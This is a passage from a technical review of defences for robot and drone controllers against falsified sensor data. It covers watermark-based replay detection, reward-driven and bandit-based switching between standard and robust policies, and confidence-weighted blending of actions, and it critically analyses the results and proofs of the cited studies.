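When the belief stays above 0.9 for a set number of windows, the supervisor switches to a damped stop. It measures the speed of the robot's tip, then reduces the target speed by a fixed fraction at every step. If that fraction were 10 per cent, the speed would halve about every 0.22 seconds. The stop doesn't use the camera, but it needs genuine measurements of the tip's position and speed, so the method protects the robot only if the attacker can't falsify the joint and tip sensors.

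### Results over 30 runs

With the secret signal, the belief crossed the threshold only after the replay began in 29 of 30 attacked runs, with a median delay of 1.23 seconds. In the remaining run, it crossed both before and after the replay began. Without the signal, it crossed in none of 30 attacked runs. With the signal but no attack, it crossed in 6 of 30 runs.

A separate test measured what happened to the robot under replay, with the secret signal active in every run.

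| Result under replay | No stop | Damped stop |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the robot came within 3 cm of the person | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Minimum clearance | 2.3 cm | 12.2 cm |
| Clearance at the end | 7.4 cm | 21.0 cm |
| Average speed at the end | 14 cm/s | 0.3 cm/s |

This is a large improvement, although zero in 30 runs is still compatible with a true rate of about 10 per cent. The 1.23-second delay also matters, because the tip travels about 17 centimetres in that time at 14 centimetres per second. At a metre per second it would travel more than a metre, and the person might be much closer than that.

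Two of the 30 stops came before the replay started. Each run had only two seconds of attack-free motion, so that is two false stops in about a minute of such motion. Early stops also make the safety figures look better than they should, as they did for the simulated car that pulled over.

The comparison without the secret signal is much less informative than it looks. When φ and φ′ are both zero, the formula gives the same expected residuals with and without an attack. κ₁ then always equals κ₀, so the belief stays at 1 per cent whatever the camera shows. If the comparison used this formula, it could only have produced zero detections and zero false alarms.

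A fairer test would have applied the CUSUM score to the runs without the signal, but Parameshwaran and colleagues report no such result. The score might have caught some replays, because the policy still reads the live joint positions, and its commands should diverge from the recorded ones as the robot's true position diverges from the recorded position.

The false alarms show a problem with the statistical model. The belief in an attack can rise from 1 to 90 per cent only if the evidence favours an attack by a factor of 891. If the model were correct, misleading evidence that strong would appear in at most one attack-free run in 891, however long the runs lasted, but it appeared in six of 30. Real forecast errors probably have more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, or persist from one window to the next. Small mistakes in 256 numbers can also add up quickly.

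A false-alarm rate of 20 per cent per run would make the robot hard to use. Requiring the belief to stay high should prevent some false alarms from causing a stop, but the study does not report how often the robot stopped in attack-free runs. Each stop also leaves the task unfinished. Because the fallback turns off the secret signal, the detector then loses much of the evidence it needs to detect when the camera feed is genuine again.

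### Adapting the signal and paying for it

A stronger signal is easier to detect but makes the robot's movements less accurate. Liu, Mo and Johansson show that in a linear system, the extra control cost and the rise in the chi-square statistic under replay are both proportional to the signal's variance.

Parameshwaran and colleagues let another learned policy choose the variance at every step. It takes into account the encoded image, the current command, the previous variance and the attack belief. The signal's standard deviation can't exceed 0.3 in any direction, which is still large for commands between −1 and 1. Training rewards the policy for

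−ω₁·(size of the signal) − ω₂·(deviation from the expected motion) + ω₃·|0.5 − c| − λ·(shortfall in distance from the person)

The weights ω₁, ω₂, ω₃ and λ set the importance of each term. The third term rewards a belief near 0 or 1, whether or not it is correct. In an attack-free run, a false belief of 0.99 gets the same reward from this term as a correct belief of 0.01, so training does little to discourage false alarms.

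The study gives no figures for how much the signal slows the arm or how often the arm still reaches its target. *DynaMark* (Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues, 2025), which developed the adaptive method for machine tools, has the best evidence on lost performance. Its experiments used a digital emulator of a Siemens controller to train versions of the method with different parts of the reward. The table gives the loss of control quality in normal operation relative to the full version.

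| Reward used in training | Relative loss of control quality | Average steps to first alarm | Share of attacked steps with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal size, control quality and detection | 1 | 1.0 | 69% |
| Detection only | 99 | 0 | 99.8% |
| Signal size and control quality only | 0.06 | 9.3 | 5% |

Training for detection alone shortens the detection delay by one step but reduces control quality about a hundred times as much, so the full version is clearly the better compromise for this machine. The delay here is also far shorter than the robot arm's, but the emulator has a single low-noise position reading instead of a camera image. The method also worked on a physical stepper motor, where the belief reached 1 within five samples of the start of a replay.

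The signal cannot be left off until an attack is suspected, because the detector needs it to find evidence of one. Aftabi and colleagues tested a simple rule that raised the signal's variance in proportion to the belief that an attack was under way. The rule had little effect on normal operation, but the signal started out so weak that detection was slower or less reliable than with the learned policy.

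A better statistical test could reduce the delay without a stronger signal. The robot arm's detector has access to the value of φ, but its belief formula uses only the variance. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (Naha, Teixeira and colleagues, 2022) instead checks whether the forecast errors are correlated with the actual random values, and adds up the evidence with CUSUM. In the paper's simulations, this detected replays sooner than a leading earlier method.

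### Whether the robot needs a secret signal

Since the method already relies on genuine joint readings, the supervisor could check them against the arm's position in the camera image without disturbing the robot's movements. *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this check for a robot foundation model in simulated handling tasks. The attacker froze the camera image on a single frame. The robot stopped safely in all 2,000 attacked runs, making an average of two small movements after detection. Without an attack, it completed 93.8 per cent of its tasks, compared with 93.0 per cent for the unprotected model.

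A frozen image is easier to detect than a moving recording because the picture stays still while the joints turn. A production-line robot may repeat the same movement thousands of times, so an attacker could synchronise an old recording with the current cycle, and the joint check might then find no mismatch. A secret signal would make every cycle slightly different, so the two methods could work well together, but neither study tested the combination.

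Encoding the camera data with secret numbers also avoids disturbing the robot, but Chen and colleagues point out that the sender and receiver then need shared information or an extra communication channel. Naha and colleagues note that encoding fails if the attacker can alter the data before it is encoded. A screen placed in front of the camera would alter the data at that stage.

Parameshwaran and colleagues assume that the attacker can't observe the secret signal, but the attacker can see the robot's response to it in the live camera images. An attacker with good video-editing software could remove the person from those images and leave the robot unchanged. The edited images would still show the correct response, because the signal moves only the robot. The secret signal can therefore expose an old recording of the whole scene, but it can't confirm that the part of the image showing the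 person is genuine.

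## Letting observed reward choose the policy

A supervisor can judge each policy by the reward it earns and try another when the reward is low, without having to detect an attack. This needs no model of the attack, and in principle it works against replay, spoofing and small calculated changes to the observations, because any harmful attack lowers the reward.

The supervisor needs a reward that the attacker can't falsify. A simulator can score every step from the true state. A drone in service has to compute its score from its own sensors, so with a false position it can score well right up to a collision. A reliable score is easier to get after a run, when an operator can check whether the parcel arrived and whether anything broke. How often this kind of supervisor can switch therefore depends on how soon a reliable score is available.

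### Comparing the reward with what the policy expected

Havens, Jiang and Sarkar (2018), in *Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries*, designed a supervisor that never sees the readings themselves. Their method, MLAH, has one policy for normal operation, one for operation under attack, and a "master agent" that decides whether to stay with the current policy or switch. The master's only input is the advantage, which measures how much better or worse things went than expected. In its simplest form, the advantage is

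A = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward for the latest step. V(s) and V(s′) are the returns that a policy's value network predicts from the readings before and after that step. Each policy has its own value network, so the master receives two numbers, one from each.

Suppose a robot normally receives a reward of 1 per step and γ is 0.99. The normal policy's expected return is then 100, and its advantage on a normal step is 1 + 99 − 100 = 0. If an attack cuts the reward to 0.2 while the readings still look normal, the policy's advantage falls to −0.8. The other policy learned under attack and its expected return is only 20, so its advantage is 0.8 in normal operation and 0 during an attack. The master therefore receives the pair (0, 0.8) without an attack and (−0.8, 0) with one. Real estimates are much noisier, but MLAH can combine several recent steps to reduce the noise.

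The master and both policies learn with PPO while attacks start and stop. The designer can train the normal policy in advance, but the other starts from random behaviour because MLAH assumes that nobody knows the attack beforehand. This is harder than choosing between two trained policies, since the system has to learn its fallback policy while under attack.

To test the policies separately from detection, Havens and colleagues first replaced the master with an oracle that is always told whether an attack is under way. They compared this with a single policy trained on the same mixture of true and false readings. Attacks started and stopped at random. If m is the chance that a clean step follows a clean one, and n the chance that a clean step follows an attacked one, the long-run share of clean steps is n / (1 − m + n). That share is one half in every attack setting tested, so the settings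 differ only in how long each attack lasts. The table gives returns relative to the best possible. Attacks were present during training and absent from the final test.

| Average length of an attack | m / n | One policy, training | Two policies, training | One policy, clean test | Two policies, clean test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 1 / – | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 200 steps | 0.995 / 0.005 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
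| 20 steps | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| 5 steps | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| 2 steps | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

Havens and colleagues' theory partly explains the pattern. If the expected return is V₀ in clean conditions and V₁ under attack, a single value network learns an average of the two and underestimates the clean value by (V₀ − V₁)(1 − m) / (1 − m + n). With a separate network for clean conditions, the error is only (V₀ − V₁)(1 − m). When attacks last 200 steps, the error is half the difference between V₀ and V₁ with a single network and 0.5% of the difference with a separate one. When attacks last two steps, both errors are half the difference, which fits the almost equal training returns. But the theory predicts the same error for the single policy in all four attack settings, while that policy's training return ranged from 0.24 to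 0.75. Havens and colleagues suggest that the policy may not distinguish rapid alternation from one steady condition.

The gap between 0.99 and 0.47 comes from a test without attacks, so it measures how much continuing to learn from false readings harms a policy. A designer can avoid that harm by freezing the standard policy before deployment, so the gap is less relevant to a supervisor than it looks. The training returns of 0.55 and 0.24 are better evidence of performance under attack, but they assume perfect detection.

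A learned master then replaced the oracle on InvertedPendulum, where a cart has to keep a pole upright. Attacks lasted 5,000 steps, with 10,000 clean steps between them, and both policies began with random behaviour. After some learning, the master almost always used one policy during attacks and the other between them. This is good evidence that advantages can reveal an attack, but it comes from a plot of the master's choices in one example. In the NIPS (2018) reviews of the paper, a reviewer asked to see the learned master's returns next to the oracle's. The main paper shows the learned master's returns only for a small grid world.

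In that 11-by-11 grid world, the attacker mirrors the agent's observed column about the centre, so an agent in the third column from the left sees itself in the third from the right. No single policy that acts only on the current reading can be best both with and without the attack, but mirroring the reading back undoes the attack completely. After training on about 40,000 actions without the attack, MLAH needed about 50,000 more to learn this remedy and when to use it. At one action per second, as in the drone traffic of Zongo and Wei, that would take 14 hours, with poor performance for much of the time. Learning to counter an attack that is harder to undo would probably take longer.

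Observed reward is a reasonable signal for choosing the policy because a successful attack lowers it below expectations, even if the attacker fools a frame predictor with a series of plausible false frames. Havens and colleagues point out that to stay hidden, the attacker would have to show readings that predict a reward as low as the one the attack causes, and they expect such readings to be very hard to compute.

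The case for letting observed reward choose the policy is convincing when every step earns a reward. A drone that earns reward only on arrival gets r = 0 throughout the flight, and as long as false readings show steady progress, its advantage stays near zero until it fails to arrive. The same NIPS reviewer raised the problem of long delays and rare rewards. Even with frequent rewards, the system has to lose some before the master can react, which matters more for a drone than for a simulated pole that can fall and start again.

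The tests were easy in two other ways. The attacks in the main experiments added random shifts from a uniform distribution or mirrored a column, without searching for the most harmful reading. MLAH also defines the attacker as unable to change the reward.

### Regret, and choosing a policy for each run

Liu and colleagues avoid the delay within a run by switching only between runs. Their method, PROTECTED, aims for low regret. Let J(π, ν) be the expected return of policy π against attacker ν. Over T runs, the regret is

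Regret(T) = max over π of Σₜ [ J(π, νₜ) − J(πₜ, νₜ) ]

Here νₜ is the attacker in run t, which may be no attack at all, and πₜ is the policy that the supervisor chose. In the break-even example, the standard policy earns 100 without an attack and 20 under attack, while the robust policy earns 85 and 70. Over ten runs, five of them attacked, the standard policy would earn 600 and the robust one 775. A supervisor that earned 725 would have a regret of 50. One that chose the better policy in every run would earn 850, so its regret would be −75. Low regret is a fairly modest target, since it only requires doing about as well as the best fixed choice.

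Ideally, regret should grow more slowly than the number of runs, so that the average loss per run shrinks towards zero. Liu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always achieve this at a reasonable speed if the comparison covers every possible policy. Their proof uses a task with H steps and two actions. One wrong action at any step forfeits the only reward, which comes at the end. The attacker shows the same meaningless reading at every step, so the controller has to guess a whole sequence of actions, and there are 2^H of them. With 20 steps that is more than a million sequences, and a failed run gives no hint about which step went wrong. (For the argument to work, the right action has to vary from step to step. The example as written keeps it the same, but this is easy to repair.)

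The attacker in this example has to make very different states look identical. Liu and colleagues note that the result may not apply when the attack budget is small and nearby states behave alike, as they often do in robotics. They leave that question open and take the more practical route of comparing the supervisor only with a small set of policies prepared in advance.

Choosing from such a set is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. PROTECTED uses a standard algorithm called EXP3. Before each run, the supervisor picks a policy at random according to a set of weights ω. After the run, it updates them:

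new ω(π) ∝ exp( η · total credit of π )

After each run, the chosen policy's total increases by the run's return divided by the policy's weight at the time, and the other totals stay the same. Dividing by the weight makes up for a rarely chosen policy's fewer updates, so on average every policy's total grows by its true return. The constant η sets how fast the weights change.

For example, take two policies with equal weights, returns on a scale from 0 to 1, and η = 0.1. The supervisor picks the robust policy, which earns 0.8. Its credit is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, and its weight rises to 54 per cent. In the next run the supervisor picks the standard policy, which earns 0.2 and gets a credit of 0.2 / 0.46 = 0.43. The robust policy's weight falls to 53 per cent. A poor run therefore doesn't lower the weight of the policy that was picked, but over many runs the better policy gains the larger weight.

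The attacker may change strategy between runs in any way. If each step earns between 0 and 1, then the expected regret per run, compared with the best of K policies, is at most

2H · √(K log K / T)

H is the number of steps and therefore the highest possible return. With five policies (K = 5) and 800 runs, K log K is 8.05, and the bound is 2H · √(8.05 / 800), or about 20 per cent of the highest possible return. The table gives other cases.

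| Runs | 2 policies | 3 policies | 5 policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24% | 36% | 57% |
| 800 | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 4% | 6% |

These are worst-case limits, and a real supervisor should usually do better. Still, the guarantee is weak for any machine for which hundreds of mediocre runs are unacceptable. At one run per minute, 800 runs take more than 13 hours.

### Finding policies worth adding

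The bound is lower for a small set of policies, but a small set may contain no policy that performs well against some attacks. Liu and colleagues define the gap as the largest amount by which a policy outside the set could beat the best one inside it, over all attackers. The regret per run compared with every possible policy is then at most the EXP3 bound plus this gap. Adding a policy raises the bound, so it is worthwhile only if it shrinks the gap by more.

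A policy is not worth adding if a random mixture of the existing ones does at least as well against every attacker. In the same example, a new policy that earns 90 without an attack and 40 under attack adds nothing, because tossing a coin to choose between the standard and robust policies earns 92.5 and 45. A new policy that earns 95 and 60 is worth adding, because a mixture that matches its 95 must use the standard policy two thirds of the time and then earns only 37 under attack. If about 23 per cent of runs are under attack, this new policy earns 5.4 more per run than either of the others.

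PROTECTED builds its set by repeating this comparison. Each round looks for the policy π that maximises

min over mixtures ω of max over attackers ν of [ J(π, ν) − average J of the mixture against ν ]

In the example, this score is 5.4. The search stops when no new policy scores above a chosen tolerance δ, and the gap is then at most δ. Liu and colleagues proved that the search always stops after a finite number of rounds.

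The exact search is too slow for neural networks, so the practical version trains a new policy and an attacker together. The new policy learns to get more reward against the attacker, while the attacker learns to widen the new policy's lead over the best existing one. The attacker therefore looks for conditions that the existing policies handle badly, whereas in ordinary robust training it tries to make the policy being trained fail. On Ant, the first policy trained for 5 million simulation steps. Each later policy started from the previous one and trained for half as long, so a set of five took 15 million steps. Liu and colleagues estimate that the whole process takes about twice as long as the earlier robust training methods they compared it with.

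A second negative result shows that, for some tasks, the number of policies in the set must grow exponentially with the number of steps, H. In the example, each step has two equally likely states, each with one correct action. At each step the attacker either reports the true state or swaps the two, following a fixed pattern. There are 2^H such patterns, and each has its own best policy. Liu and colleagues proved that any set with fewer than 2^H policies has a gap of at least 1/4.

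In a run worth H, the loss can be far larger than the minimum of a quarter of one step's reward. With 100 steps and five policies, a short calculation shows that some pattern limits the best of the five to about 59 correct actions, while the ideal policy gets all 100. The attacks in robot simulations seem to require much less varied responses. On all four simulated robots tested, three policies were enough to beat the earlier methods, and seven did better than three.

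### Where the gains on Ant and Walker2d came from

PROTECTED with five policies outperformed the earlier robust policies on both robots. The table compares it with WocaR-PPO, the strongest of those policies in most of these tests, and with a control in which EXP3 chooses among WocaR-PPO and two other earlier robust policies.

| Robot and method | Clean return | Return under SA-RL | Return under PA-AD |
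|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, WocaR-PPO | 5,596 | 3,822 | 3,164 |
| Ant, EXP3 with three earlier policies | 5,617 | 3,889 | 3,246 |
| Ant, PROTECTED | 5,769 | 4,524 | 4,312 |
| Walker2d, WocaR-PPO | 4,156 | 3,770 | 2,722 |
| Walker2d, EXP3 with three earlier policies | 4,193 | 4,069 | 3,158 |
| Walker2d, PROTECTED | 6,319 | 6,085 | 5,803 |

On Ant under PA-AD, letting EXP3 choose among three existing policies raised the return by 82, and replacing those policies with the PROTECTED set raised it by another 1,066. On Walker2d, the gains were 436 and 2,645. Most of the improvement therefore came from better policies rather than switching. The existing policies were all trained for the worst case, so EXP3 had only similar policies to choose from.

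Like the BARPO paper, Liu and colleagues suggest that ordinary robust training often gets stuck at a poor solution, and that requiring each new policy to beat the old ones helps training escape it. They found some support for this by training 21 policies with each method. On Ant, the best WocaR-PPO policy earned 4,273 under PA-AD, close to the 4,406 of the best PROTECTED set, although the median WocaR-PPO policy earned far less. An operator could therefore get much of the benefit on Ant by training one robust policy many times and keeping the best. That would not have been enough on Walker2d, where the best WocaR-PPO policy earned 4,239 and the best PROTECTED set earned 6,052.

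The Walker2d result is somewhat uncertain because the paper gives PROTECTED's median return under PA-AD as 5,803 in one place and 4,239 in another. The second figure and its margin of error exactly match those reported for the best WocaR-PPO policy, so it is probably a copying mistake. Both figures are well above 2,722.

On HalfCheetah, the robot with the best case for a supervisor, PROTECTED earned 7,095 without an attack and 4,411 under PA-AD, compared with 6,032 and 4,269 for WocaR-PPO. Under SA-RL it earned slightly less than WocaR-PPO, 5,089 against 5,365. Its return without an attack is far below the 10,985 that Nakanishi and colleagues measured for standard SAC. The bandit could gain more from a set that included a fast but fragile policy like SAC, but Liu and colleagues did not test such a set.

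Against an unchanging attacker, the supervisor needed up to 800 runs to identify the best policy. These scores cover only 50 runs each, so they were probably measured after its weights had settled.

The tests with intermittent attacks on Ant are closer to the conditions a supervisor is meant for. In one series, PA-AD attacks switched on and off with periods between 100 and 1,000 runs. In another, the attacker could start or stop every 50 runs and did so with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. PROTECTED had a higher average return than two fixed robust policies in every case. The weights moved noticeably within each period, which suggests that different policies were best with and without the attack.

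EXP3 can nevertheless be slow to switch back after an attack ends, because it never discounts old rewards. Suppose the robust policy in the running example has been through 100 attacked runs. It earns 50 points more per run than the standard policy, so it leads by 5,000 points. When the attacks stop, the standard policy regains only 15 points per run and needs 333 clean runs, on average, to catch up. It may need many more if its weight has fallen so low that the supervisor rarely tries it. This doesn't violate the regret bound, since the robust policy is still the best fixed choice over the whole period.

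### Letting old evidence fade

A supervisor can recover faster if it gives less weight to older results. Panda and Guo (2025), in *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace*, a later and retitled version of their drone-switching study, use discounted Thompson sampling for this. The supervisor keeps two counts for each policy k, successes Sₖ and failures Fₖ, and repeats the following steps:

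1. For each policy, draw a random number from a Beta distribution with parameters Sₖ + a₀ and Fₖ + b₀. The constants a₀ and b₀ describe the initial belief about its success rate.
2. Use the policy with the highest number, and record a success or a failure.
3. Multiply all the old counts by a discount, here 0.8, then add the new result to the count of the policy just used.

The draws vary widely for a policy with little recent evidence, so the supervisor tries it again from time to time. It keeps doing so because the discount shrinks the counts of an unused policy by a fifth at every step, which leaves 11 per cent of the policy's evidence after ten steps.

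The drone in the study has to reach a goal without hitting moving obstacles. The supervisor can choose the standard policy or one of four action-robust policies. In training, those policies shared control with an adversary, so that the executed action was

(1 − α) · policy's action + α · adversary's action

with α set to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. Training used one moving obstacle and testing used four.

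The successes and failures do not come from the flight, however. They come from a measure that Panda and Guo call the value distribution shift. The supervisor attacks its own observation with a gradient-based method of strength ε. It then compares the standard policy's predicted returns on the original observations with each policy's predicted returns on the attacked ones. The difference d is the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount by which the predictions must move for one distribution to match the other. Policy k then gets a success probability of

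pₖ = c · (smallest d) / dₖ

where c is a constant. If the distances are 2, 4 and 8, the policies get probabilities of c, c/2 and c/4. The supervisor tosses a simulated coin with probability pₖ to decide whether its chosen policy succeeded.

Panda and Guo report that, in simulated flights under a 50-step PGD attack, their method earned an average reward about 50 per cent higher than the benchmark methods. The share of flights without a conflict was about 5 per cent higher than with a policy trained on attacked observations, and about 10 per cent higher than with an earlier action-robust method. The policy trained on attacked observations varied less in its number of conflicts from flight to flight, but earned a lower reward.

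Switching also gave the highest reward in a spoofing test that shifted the drone's position by 0.04 to 0.06 units at each step. The route is about 13 units long and the drone's protection radius is 1.5 units, so this is a mild attack unless the shifts accumulate.

The sampling method's contribution is much less clear. Ordinary Thompson sampling and two other bandit algorithms earned about the same reward as the discounted version, although the discounted version had more conflict-free flights under strong attacks. The policy with α = 0.3 also had the highest success probability at nearly every attack strength, though α = 0.2 was better at ε = 1.0. Flying the α = 0.3 policy all the time would be an obvious comparison, but the benchmarks do not include it.

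The supervisor also probably doesn't need a bandit algorithm. Bandit algorithms are useful when the success rates are unknown, but this supervisor calculates every pₖ before it tosses a coin, so it could pick the largest.

### What the drone's score can measure in service

A bigger problem is that computing the score requires the true observation. In the simulator, the program has that observation and can attack it to see how far the predicted returns move. A drone under attack has only the false observation, so the program would add its own attack to the attacker's and measure how sensitive each policy is around the wrong position. The score would not detect the attacker's change. If the drone had a trusted sensor that supplied the true observation, it could fly on that sensor and would not need to switch.

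The designer could calculate the scores in advance from clean simulated flights, which is close to how Panda and Guo train the sampler. They ran 800 steps at each attack strength, raising ε by 0.5 each time up to 2.5. This gives a table of the best policy for each strength. To use the table in flight, the supervisor would still need a detector to tell it how strong the current attack is.

The score can also mislead when observations are clean. It compares the standard policy's predictions with those of other policies, whose networks were trained to predict returns with an adversary partly in control. If one of those networks predicts 10 points less everywhere, its distance is about 10 even without an attack. The opposite error is more dangerous, because a network whose predicted return doesn't fall as a collision approaches will show little shift and get a good score. The analysis rules this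 out by assuming that the change in true return is at most a constant times d.

On that assumption, Panda and Guo set out to prove that the system is antifragile, meaning that it improves under stress. The argument starts from a lower bound on the expected reward R at time t:

R(t) ≥ R₀ − L · d(t)

R₀ is the reward without an attack, and L is the constant from the assumption. As the supervisor learns to choose better policies, d falls and the right-hand side rises. The next step in the proof is to differentiate both sides and conclude that R must rise as well. But an inequality between two quantities does not imply the same inequality between their rates of change. For example, the lower bound can rise from 50 to 60 while the reward falls from 90 to 70 and stays above the bound.

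The conclusion that the reward's rate of increase stays above zero in the limit also can't be right as stated, because the reward would then grow without end. In the same proof, d settles at its minimum, where the bound stops rising.

The earlier claim that the supervisor eventually chooses the best policy with a probability approaching 1 has a similar weakness. With a discount of 0.8, the counts for a policy never total more than five, equivalent to five coin tosses. That is too few to reliably separate a success rate of 90 per cent from one of 80 per cent, however long the flight lasts. A discount closer to 1 would allow finer distinctions but make the supervisor slower to react to a change, the same trade-off as with any detector's memory.

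Even a correct proof along these lines would show only that the supervisor gets better at picking from its five policies while an attack continues. That adaptation would be useful, but antifragility requires better performance as attacks get stronger, and in the study's measurements the value shift of every policy grew with ε. The evidence for the method therefore comes mainly from the simulated flights.

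### Testing controllers without starting again

Bandit algorithms also usually assume that one choice doesn't affect the next. This is reasonable when every run starts afresh, as in PROTECTED, but false during a flight, where a good policy may look bad because it took over close to an obstacle.

Sun and Jadbabaie solve a version of this problem for linear systems. The supervisor has N models of the system, each with its own controller, and one of the models is correct. The system never resets between trials, and a wrong controller may make it unstable. After each trial, the controller scores 1 if it passes two tests and 0 otherwise.

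The first test checks for instability. It assumes the controller's model is correct, estimates the starting state from the first few measurements of the trial, and then predicts the final measurement. The controller fails if the prediction is too far off. Because the test estimates the starting state afresh, a bad start doesn't count against a good controller. A destabilising controller has at least a 40 per cent chance of failing each trial, so its chance of passing five is at most about 8 per cent if the trials are independent. The second test fits a model to the measurements and checks whether it agrees with the controller's model.

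For the next trial, the supervisor chooses the controller with the highest value of

average score + √(a / q)

where q is the number of times it has tried that controller, and a sets how much it explores. With a = 1, a controller that averages 0.9 over 100 trials gets 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0. One that averages 0.6 over five trials gets 0.6 + 0.45 = 1.05, so it goes next. After a fixed number of trials, the supervisor commits to the controller it has used most.

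The number of steps needed to find the right controller among N candidates grows in proportion to N log² N, compared with N² for Sun and Jadbabaie's earlier method. With 100 candidates, ignoring constants, that is about 2,100 compared with 10,000. The saving matters for a large collection of controllers but hardly at all for a choice between one standard and one robust policy. The more useful contribution for a supervisor is a way to score a controller fairly partway through a run, with a guarantee on how long this takes.

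The guarantee assumes that there is no attacker, that the measurements contain only independent, normally distributed noise, and that the true system stays the same throughout. An attacker who can falsify the measurements can make the right controller fail or help a dangerous one pass.

A replay might be detectable during the trials. The method adds a known random signal to the commands to identify the system, much like the secret signal in the robot-arm study, so replayed measurements should fail the second test whichever controller is in charge. Every candidate would then score zero, which would alert the supervisor but give it no basis for choosing among them. If the replay began after the supervisor had committed to a controller, this sign would be missing because the trials would have ended.

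## Mixing the two policies' actions instead of switching

A supervisor doesn't have to give one policy full control. It can blend the two actions at every step:

action = λ · (untrusted policy's action) + (1 − λ) · (robust policy's action)

The confidence weight λ is between 0 and 1. "Untrusted" means only that the policy has no guarantee, which is also true of a standard policy. PROTECTED also weights policies, but its weights are the probabilities of choosing each policy for a whole run.

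The theory comes from research on algorithms that use fallible predictions. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) survey that field in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* and warn that papers define λ differently. Here a larger λ means more trust, which is the reverse of the survey's convention.

### Consistency and robustness

These studies count costs instead of rewards. They divide an algorithm's cost by the lowest cost possible with perfect foresight, and call the worst case of this ratio the competitive ratio. An algorithm is c-consistent if the ratio never exceeds c when the untrusted source is right, and r-robust if it never exceeds r, however wrong the source is.

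The survey's running example is a skier who can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them, here for 10, without knowing how long the season will last. With no forecast, the best fixed rule is to buy on day 10, which costs at most 1.9 times the minimum possible. Suppose a forecast predicts a long season, and the skier partly trusts it and buys on day 5. If the forecast is right, the skier pays 14 instead of 10, so the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.4. But if the season ends on day 5, the skier pays 14 instead of 5, which raises the worst-case ratio from 1.9 to 2.8.

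### A linear system with untrusted forecasts

Tongxin Li is the first author of the four control studies below. The earliest, Li, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions*, considers the linear system

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + wₜ

Here x is the deviation from a target, u is the action and w is a disturbance such as wind. The cost adds up the squares of the deviations and actions, with weights Q and R. Before the run, the controller receives a forecast ŵ of every disturbance. The λ-confident control law is

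uₜ = −K xₜ − λ (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹ Bᵀ Σ (Fᵀ)^(τ−t) P ŵ_τ

The sum runs over the current and all later steps τ. The first term corrects the present deviation with a fixed gain K. The second term compensates in advance for the forecast disturbances. In it, P converts a deviation into future cost, and F = A − BK describes how deviations shrink under the first term alone. With λ = 0, this is the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard controller that does not use forecasts. With λ = 1, the controller relies on the forecasts fully.

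The competitive ratio is at most

1 + 2h · min{ λ²E/OPT + (1 − λ)²/C, 1/C + λ²W/OPT }

E is a weighted measure of the forecast errors, W measures the size of the forecasts in the same way, and OPT is the lowest possible cost. The constants h and C depend on the system. If 2h and C are both 1 and E is a quarter of OPT, the first expression limits the ratio to 1.25 with full trust, 2 with no trust, and 1.2 with λ = 0.8.

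The second expression limits the damage from bad forecasts, but it grows with W. A fixed λ scales down a false forecast without capping it, so at λ = 0.1, a forecast 100 times too large still has ten times its proper effect.

The same paper first analyses a hard switch that follows the forecasts until their total error passes a threshold, then ignores them permanently. The switch is close to perfect on two formal measures, consistency and robustness. It matches the optimum when forecasts are exact, and over long runs it is as robust as the best controller without forecasts. But the proof sets the threshold so low that one tiny error makes the switch ignore all later forecasts. Consistency and robustness cover only perfect forecasts and the worst case, so a designer also needs to know how performance worsens as forecast errors grow between those extremes. Zhao and colleagues use "smoothness"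 for a guarantee that covers this range.

The best λ depends on the forecast error, which nobody knows in advance. Li and colleagues therefore recalculate λ at every step from the disturbances seen so far:

λ = Σ (actual effect · forecast effect) / Σ (forecast effect)²

This is the slope of a regression line through the origin, with effects weighted by their influence on cost. If actual disturbances are typically half as large as forecast, λ settles near 0.5. The ratio is then at most 1 + 2h·E/(OPT + C·E), plus a term for how much the disturbances and forecasts vary over time. The fraction never exceeds 2h/C, however large the error, but the variation term can be large when the wind is gusty. The proof also assumes that λ stays between 0 and 1, an assumption that fails if the forecasts consistently have the wrong sign.

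In simulations, a robot followed a cloud-shaped path that it learned one point at a time, and a charging station kept its batteries near a target level. The team repeated the runs with random forecast errors at each error level and reported the worst result. The learned weight did almost as well as the best fixed weight chosen in hindsight.

### A short and a long attack

A drone holding its position along one line shows how a gradual weight differs from a hard switch. Every second, the wind pushes the drone w = 1 metre off target, and the drone can move far enough to cancel the push. If it acts on a forecast ŵ with weight λ, it ends the second w − λŵ metres from the target, and its penalty is the square of that distance. Normally the forecast is correct, so trusting it fully (λ = 1) gives a penalty of 0. If an attacker reverses the forecast to −1, full trust leaves the drone 2 metres from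 the target, for a penalty of 4. Ignoring the forecast (λ = 0) gives a penalty of 1 in both cases.

The gradual rule starts with λ = 1 and, after each second, adjusts it in the direction that would have reduced the last miss:

new λ = λ + 0.2 · ŵ · (w − λŵ), kept between 0 and 1

During an attack, λ falls from 1 to 0.6, then to 0.28, 0.02 and 0. After the attack, it closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 1 every second. The table gives total costs over 100 seconds, with the attack starting in the 21st second.

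| Rule | No attack | 2-second attack | 50-second attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the forecast | 0 | 8 | 200 |
| Always ignore it | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Switch after two bad forecasts, never return | 0 | 86 | 86 |
| Switch after two bad forecasts, return after five good ones | 0 | 13 | 61 |
| Gradual weight | 0 | 8 | 58 |

Most of the difference comes from being able to return, which a hard switch can also do. A switch that reacts to the first bad forecast and returns after five good ones would have costs of 10 and 58, almost the same as the gradual weight. All the rules that start with full trust allow the first 2-metre miss, so a gradual weight doesn't help if a 2-metre miss means a collision.

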